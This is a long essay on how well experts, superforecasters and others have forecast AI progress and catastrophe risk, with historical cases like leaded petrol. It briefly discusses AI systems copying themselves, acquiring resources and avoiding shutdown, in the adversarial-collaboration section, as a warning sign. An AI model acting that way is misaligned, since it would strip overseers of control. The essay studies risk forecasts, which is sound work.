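AI Impacts' surveys provide a longer record of researchers' forecasts. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Levermore (2023) found that they had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that AI had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast, so their forecasts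 were not obviously too early or too late.

The 2022 panel of researchers did far worse. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nine milestones arrived earlier than the panel's median prediction and none arrived later. The panel predicted that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a system had already beaten champions in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five of the milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

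Alexander suspects that many respondents in both years picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as three for easy things and five to ten for harder ones. A panel that always answers "in about six years" will seem accurate if it is asked six years before a breakthrough, but not if it is asked three months before. The 2016 panel's good score also covered only milestones whose forecast dates had arrived. That excluded its forecast of 2066 for theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, which was about forty years too late.

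Small changes of wording produced very different dates. Grace and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. In the previous year's survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The two answers should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If the researchers had a worked-out view, their answers would probably not shift by decades with the phrasing, so a novice should be suspicious of any single date from these surveys.

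### The XPT's forecasts after three years

The XPT gave a cleaner comparison because domain experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at about the same time. It had 169 participants in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

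| What AI achieved | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average, the experts thought these outcomes about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did. All four results depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, multiplying the separate ratios would make them about 65 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Neither group did well. If the Olympiad question is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' Brier score on it is 0.84 and the superforecasters'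 is 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were nearly equal in accuracy. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about the technologies they study.

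Individuals in both groups forecast much more accurately than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula. Many questions favored the formulas because they were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Even so, a novice who has a graph of the last few years' results should want a specific reason before trusting anyone who expects the trend to change.

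### A standing panel of experts

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which forecasts AI's progress and effects every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also give forecasts. Tetlock and Narayanan, a leading sceptic of AI catastrophe, helped design the panel.

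The experts expected more progress than the public on most questions and slightly more than the superforecasters. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists mostly made similar forecasts. The whole panel's forecasts differed noticeably from those of the heads of AI companies, most of whom expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. However, only 20 of the 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show how ordinary staff there would forecast.

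One of the panel's long-range questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these seven famous unsolved problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The median expert put the chance at 60 percent, with a quarter of the experts above 81 percent and a quarter below 30 percent. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

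A 60 percent forecast for something that happens has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But the panel had also given it only a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, which scores 0.64. The experts were right that AI would probably do it but badly wrong about when. They were still closer than AI Impacts' respondents, who in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, as reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

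Another early LEAP result, about the speed of AI progress, needed correcting. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each one. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23 percent chance that it would happen. That was a mistake, because the predicted share of the panel choosing a scenario is not the scenario's probability. A pollster who is certain that a party will win 40 percent of the vote has not given it a 40 percent chance of winning the election. Readers pointed this out, and the institute changed the wording within weeks.

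By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question was about METR's time horizon, which measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert needs for them. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037.

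Panellists also forecast when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a commercial system that does almost all desk work better than most professionals at an affordable cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. That gap is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. But the superforecasters now have the earlier date, the reverse of 2022, so a novice who learned from the XPT that superforecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress would be relying on old information.

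Even these newer forecasts were soon out of date. When the survey opened, AI could reliably complete tasks of 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares all these groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

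Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, includes his own misses. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most panellists expected, but AI scored 94 percent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group, but AI reached 53 percent a year before that date. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

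He gives two explanations for his errors. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. He also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. On his account, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a score can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

Todd has a stake in the verdict, because in March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and readers accused him of believing company hype. His figures for the superforecasters and experts are easy to check, since LEAP records them. His case for the company leaders is looser and rests on a rule of thumb. He suggests that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Taking up to three times as long is a small error for someone planning next year's budget, but a five-year promise that slipped in the same proportion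 could take 15 years.

The leaders also disagreed with one another. In December 2024 Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected something like AGI in five to ten years. Company leaders can therefore look wildly optimistic or quite sober, depending on whom a reviewer quotes.

### Were the forecasts for 2025 so far off?

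One group of forecasters was much more accurate than Todd's verdict suggests. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with what had happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
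| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

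The forecasters had mostly found the survey through social media and a newsletter about AI. About three-quarters had some experience in the field, usually five years or less, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts for FrontierMath were more accurate than those of LEAP's far more eminent panel. The panel answered months later, but most of its members still expected a score below 32 percent by the end of 2026.

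Close attention to the field explains these people's accuracy better than a tendency to predict fast progress does. That tendency may have helped in a year when progress was fast, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were also no more accurate on the research benchmarks than those who expected them later. News helped as well. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25. People who answered before then predicted scores that were much too low, while later answers were slightly too high.

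*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

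AI 2027's writers graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Taking the median of the individual predictions instead of grouping them first would have given 84 percent in February. On the time horizon, progress matched one version of their model but ran at two-thirds of the pace shown in a graph they had published by mistake. Still, most readers in 2025 would have called the scenario extreme, and it came closer than LEAP's typical expert. If progress continues at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its writers project that the jump to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, which nobody can check yet.

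### Sales, jobs and other people's workplaces

The groups rank differently on questions about what the world does with AI. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue. The newsletter readers were off by a factor of almost two, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, although correcting it would not have closed the gap. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may turn out too high.

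The cautious forecasters have so far been right about the economy as a whole. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. The newsletter readers, who forecast benchmark results so well, expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

Two famous wrong forecasts by insiders fit this pattern. In 2016 Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only reading images. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later that was not true at most companies, although Amodei said it was true at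 Anthropic.

In both cases the insider had a fair idea of where the technology was going but misjudged how quickly other workplaces would change. A radiologist also talks to patients and other doctors, and a bank cannot rewrite its software as freely as an AI company can. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt new technology slowly would have been a better guide here than the insiders' forecasts. That argument should not be taken too far, though, because judging by the revenue figures, businesses have been buying AI much faster than almost anyone expected.

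### How the choice of forecasts changes the ranking

The experts come out well ahead on the XPT's AI questions alone, but the result is a draw across all 38 questions. The choice of which predictions to score can also favour one side in less obvious ways. A prediction that AI will do something by a distant date can come true early, but it cannot fail until that date. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 20 percent chance by 2026 and a 60 percent chance by 2040, and these odds are right. About two of the ten will have happened by 2026. Someone who reviews only the milestones AI has reached by then will find two that came years ahead of the forecaster's expected date and none that came late, and will conclude that the forecaster expected progress to be too slow.

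Scoring what the forecaster said about 2026 for all ten milestones, including the eight that have not happened, would fix this problem. The objection weakens any verdict based only on the Millennium problems. It does not apply to the FrontierMath forecasts, because they predicted a score for a particular date and AI had already far exceeded that score.

Milestones also differ in how hard people are trying to reach them. The 2016 panel was 90 percent sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023. AI had not done so by then, probably because no leading laboratory had tried. Companies work hard on popular benchmarks, so a list of those will favour forecasters who expect fast progress. Results from a different period can favour those who expect slower progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that when the Metaculus crowd was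 too optimistic about AI, it was usually far too optimistic.

Public bets are the easiest forecasts to cherry-pick. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy". In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mention a similar disagreement from 2025, in which Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters and the economist Tyler Cowen thought one or two. The following July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported rough parity, which favours Cowen. Schmidt and Cowen clearly won these disagreements, but the examples don't show how often either of them is wrong.

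The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction, points out that AGI forecasters have very few settled predictions from which to learn how reliable they are. It also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict. LEAP comes close to a fair comparison of forecasters, because it fixes its questions in advance and everyone answers them in the same few weeks, but it lacks the insiders whose accuracy the public most needs to know. If Amodei, Altman and Hassabis answered its questions each month along with everyone else, nobody would have to reconstruct their record from interviews.

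## Does a good short-term record show whom to trust about catastrophe?

People who forecast AI benchmarks well understand something about AI, so a novice might reasonably want to trust them about catastrophe too. The best test of this idea is the XPT, a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity in which the same people forecast both near-term events and the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who did best on the near-term events were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the other participants.

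### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 studied threats to humanity in general. (A summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute gives the totals for experts and superforecasters the wrong way round, although its own table includes 88 superforecasters.)

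Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's written arguments. Participants could change their forecasts throughout.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had explained a few months earlier why an ordinary tournament would not suit the subject. Forecasters would have to wait decades to learn whether they were right, and near events that reliably signal a distant disaster are hard to find. The XPT's organisers therefore used a conventional scoring rule only for questions with answers by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters give their own estimate and also predict what other experts and superforecasters will say. The closer those predictions are, the higher the score.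 The organisers also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

Hadshar reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. The experts with lower estimates may have had better judgment, since there is some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But the top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters beat the experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another a lot.

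### What the participants predicted

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The median estimates for AI were as follows.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
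| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is almost eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters still considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

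Estimates of very small probabilities like these are unreliable. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("one in X") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but they too have had little practice with such small numbers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organisers says that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20 and 80 percent.

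*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to using a single probability. Its example is a die with a star on one side and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, and a single number hides how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. On this view, a forecaster who says 3 percent should also say how much higher or lower the figure could reasonably be.

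Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were. But this pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that someone who fears AI systems that do not exist yet will naturally give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

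### Accuracy and worry

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is a reason not to settle the dispute by pointing to one camp's scores, but it has limits. Thirty-eight questions are a noisy test of skill, and the noise makes any correlation between skill and worry look weaker. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and the noise halves it to 0.1. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces a correlation that large, so researchers could easily miss a real one. The scores also combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, so a participant who understood AI unusually well could still look average. Scoring only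 the AI questions would be more relevant, but several of those depended on the same unexpected jump in language models.

Another problem is how far ahead people are forecasting. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the average question in one study of superforecasters stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat a simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. The XPT asked people to forecast 78 years ahead.

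### Why waiting would not settle the question

If the short-term scores cannot show who is right, perhaps events will. Suppose a novice considers the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent equally likely to be the correct chance of extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio for the experts' figure is the chance of survival on their view divided by the chance of survival on the superforecasters' view:

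0.97 ÷ 0.9962 = 0.974

If extinction has not happened by 2100, the odds that the experts were right fall only from 1:1 to 0.974:1, or from a probability of 50 percent to about 49.3 percent. Even after that 78-year wait from 2022, people would have almost no idea which group had been right. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.9 in the experts' favour (0.03 ÷ 0.0038), but it would leave at most a few thousand people alive.

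A long series of similar questions could distinguish between the two views. Suppose there are many unrelated possible disasters, each of which would leave survivors who could check the forecasts. One group gives each disaster a 3 percent chance and the other gives it 0.38 percent. Each disaster that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first group by 7.9, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.974. We can add the natural logarithms of these factors, 2.066 and −0.0267, instead of multiplying the factors themselves.

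If 3 percent is right, the average change per question is:

0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.0361 towards the first group

If 0.38 percent is right, it is:

0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.066 = 0.0187 towards the second group

Humanity gets only one attempt at the question about AI, but to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct group, a novice would need on average about 83 questions if 3 percent is right and about 160 if 0.38 percent is right. These figures are the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) divided by the average gain in log odds per question, which is 0.0361 in the first case and 0.0187 in the second.

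Early warnings could help the public judge sooner whether to trust experts or superforecasters about catastrophe, but only if the two groups make different short-term predictions. If both give an event a 30 percent chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not it happens, so the outcome favors neither group. Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute admit that many of the XPT's short-term questions had this fault, because experts and superforecasters answered them similarly while disagreeing strongly about extinction.

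### Did the two sides have a proper argument?

Some participants thought the tournament was a poor test of whether people could agree. McCluskey (2023) took part as a superforecaster and writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he may have missed some experts. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of the technology.

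The experts were also unusual in that about 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones who cared most about existential risk. The experts' 3 percent estimate is close to the 5 percent median in AI Impacts' much larger survey, though that survey covered a broader set of outcomes.

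McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He made some progress with someone who thought AI could never understand cause and effect, by pointing him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. Superforecasters also outnumbered AI experts 88 to 27 on the question about extinction from AI, which McCluskey thinks put mild social pressure on the experts.

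Where opinions did converge, they may have converged on the wrong answer, so agreement doesn't prove that the debate went well. During the discussions, the AI experts cut their forecast of the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million, much nearer to the $100 million that people sceptical of AI risk forecast for 2030. By July 2023, McCluskey had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model that Anthropic was planning.

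### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. Rosenberg and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given extinction from AI less than a 1 percent chance in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

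Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which each summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both sides could explain the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
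|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has one of several very bad effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

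An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The very bad effects in the last row also included the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being. The two camps therefore agreed that AI would become very capable and might eventually do great harm. They disagreed about how soon AI would overpower people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

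Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent. Another of the six chose a lower estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which is the kind of change the organisers had hoped for.

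Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations. When researchers asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

The organisers asked both camps to look for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the most useful was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants gave this a 25 percent chance, and the sceptics 1 percent. If it happened, the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. But for a typical pair with one person from each camp, learning whether it happened would be expected to narrow the gap between their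 estimates only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If a sceptic at 0.1 percent thought there was a 20 percent chance of moving up to 1 percent, that average would be at least 0.2 percent, twice the sceptic's stated probability. The sceptic can therefore give such a move at most a 10 percent chance. More generally, anyone who is nearly certain must think a large change of mind unlikely.

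The Hugging Face break-in resembles part of the test the two camps had agreed on, but breaking into a computer does not show that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics had said they distrusted theoretical arguments and would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, so new estimates from the same 22 people would be useful.

The most informative near-term question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk, and for the concerned participants it was whether respected alignment researchers would. People in both camps were therefore relying partly on their peers, and a novice who defers to one of them may be deferring to whomever that person trusts. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind by their peers as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared. That is sensible, but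 it means that the 11 estimates in each camp were not independent.

### Reasoning from the past and reasoning from what is new

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Insurers use base rates to price fire cover without inspecting the wiring in every house. Similarly, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and added that extinction by 2100 would need many unusual things to go wrong in a short time.

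The concerned participants put more weight on what makes AI unlike earlier inventions, such as the possibility that it will pursue its own goals and outthink the people trying to stop it. They also had their own base rate, which is that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which past cases AI resembles.

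A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose AI has no chance of wiping out humanity this century if it is like earlier technologies, and a 50 percent chance if it is like the arrival of a more intelligent species. A forecaster would reach the concerned group's 20 percent by giving the second comparison a 40 percent chance of being right, and the sceptics' 0.12 percent by giving it less than a quarter of 1 percent. The sceptics' figure therefore requires a lot of confidence in the comparison with earlier technologies, which is the main reason to doubt the lowest estimates. The sceptics could reply that 50 percent is far too high, because mammoths did not design humans or test them before release, and people would fight back.

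Base rates are less useful for human extinction than for fires or plane crashes, because a clean record is weaker evidence of safety. Anyone who looks for past human extinctions will find none, however dangerous the past was, since an extinction would have left nobody to look.

Arguments from AI's particular features can also fail, because they usually involve several steps and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the conclusion. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration suggested that the concerned camp needs long arguments because it predicts a break with history, whereas sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against this one. That failure is some evidence, but those people earned their records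 on questions where the past was usually a good guide. If a forecaster gives a 0.1 percent chance to each of 30 independent events that really have a 2 percent chance, there is about a 55 percent chance that none of them will happen and the forecaster will look excellent.

### Do people who underrated AI's speed underrate its danger?

The superforecasters in the XPT gave much lower probabilities than the AI experts did to advances that AI later made. If they thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise their estimates. Some of them did give slow progress as a reason. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics said that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction.

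A survey after the XPT gives some idea of how large the correction should be. Hadshar reports what participants said about extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, or to transform the world as profoundly as that would.

| Group | AI extinction risk by 2100 | Extinction risk by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
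| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk and the experts tripled theirs. The experts' figure therefore fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Only about 23 experts answered, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Still, the answers suggest that a novice who thinks the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress should raise the superforecasters' estimate to around 1 percent, not to the experts' 6 percent. The rest of the gap comes from different views of what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and benchmark scores don't test those views.

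One reason not to give the experts too much credit for their better forecasts of AI is that they may expect dramatic change everywhere. They were too optimistic about climate technology, and they gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear war and disease. People with that tendency could be right about AI's speed and still overestimate its danger.

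Forecasts of AI's speed and of its danger are partly related, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults. More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent, so if he says so, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI's speed will be 9. A novice should use a much smaller ratio for the experts' view of AI's danger, perhaps 1.2 to 1.5, because in the XPT, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no link to how worried they were about the distant future.

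## Who was right when builders and outside scientists disagreed about earlier technologies?

Forecasting scores can't settle whom to trust about AI catastrophe, so some people turn to history. Most people remember disputes like the one over leaded petrol, in which a company called its product safe, an outside scientist disagreed, and the scientist turned out to be right. The Space Shuttle, nuclear reactors, recombinant DNA and the Large Hadron Collider fit this pattern only in part, or not at all.

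### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, American engineers discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol made car engines run more smoothly. Some workers who made the additive soon died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 the US Public Health Service called a conference. Yandell Henderson of Yale University wanted a law to prevent anything similar. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the additive's seller, the Ethyl Corporation, opposed him.

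Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls Kehoe the lead industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe argued that everyone naturally absorbs and excretes some lead, that lead is harmless below a certain level, and that the public was safely below it. For decades, much of the research on lead in people came from his laboratory, and industry paid for it. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, concludes that the industry ignored early warnings and, as leaded petrol became more profitable, financed scientists willing to support it.

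Most experts believed that nature and industry contributed about equally to the lead people took in, and that the total was safe. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), challenged this view. He had measured lead to work out the age of the Earth, and had learned how easily outside lead contaminates a sample. According to Caltech, Patterson argued in 1965 that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors and were suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

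Needleman took part in the history he tells. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests, although none had obvious lead poisoning. Americans' blood lead levels fell as refiners took lead out of petrol. By his count, the country needed 60 years to remove the lead that industry had introduced in two. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he was one of Kehoe's opponents, but the historian Kovarik reaches much the same verdict.

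A layperson in 1965 could have learned who paid Kehoe and noticed that many of the reassurances depended on one laboratory, so a hundred doctors repeating them added little evidence. Credentials would have misled people, though. Kehoe was a doctor who had studied lead in the human body for 40 years, while Patterson, a geochemist, seemed to be judging a question outside his field. But how much lead is natural is a geochemical question, and Patterson was the better expert on it. It took medical researchers to determine whether the extra lead harmed children.

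### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped past one of them.

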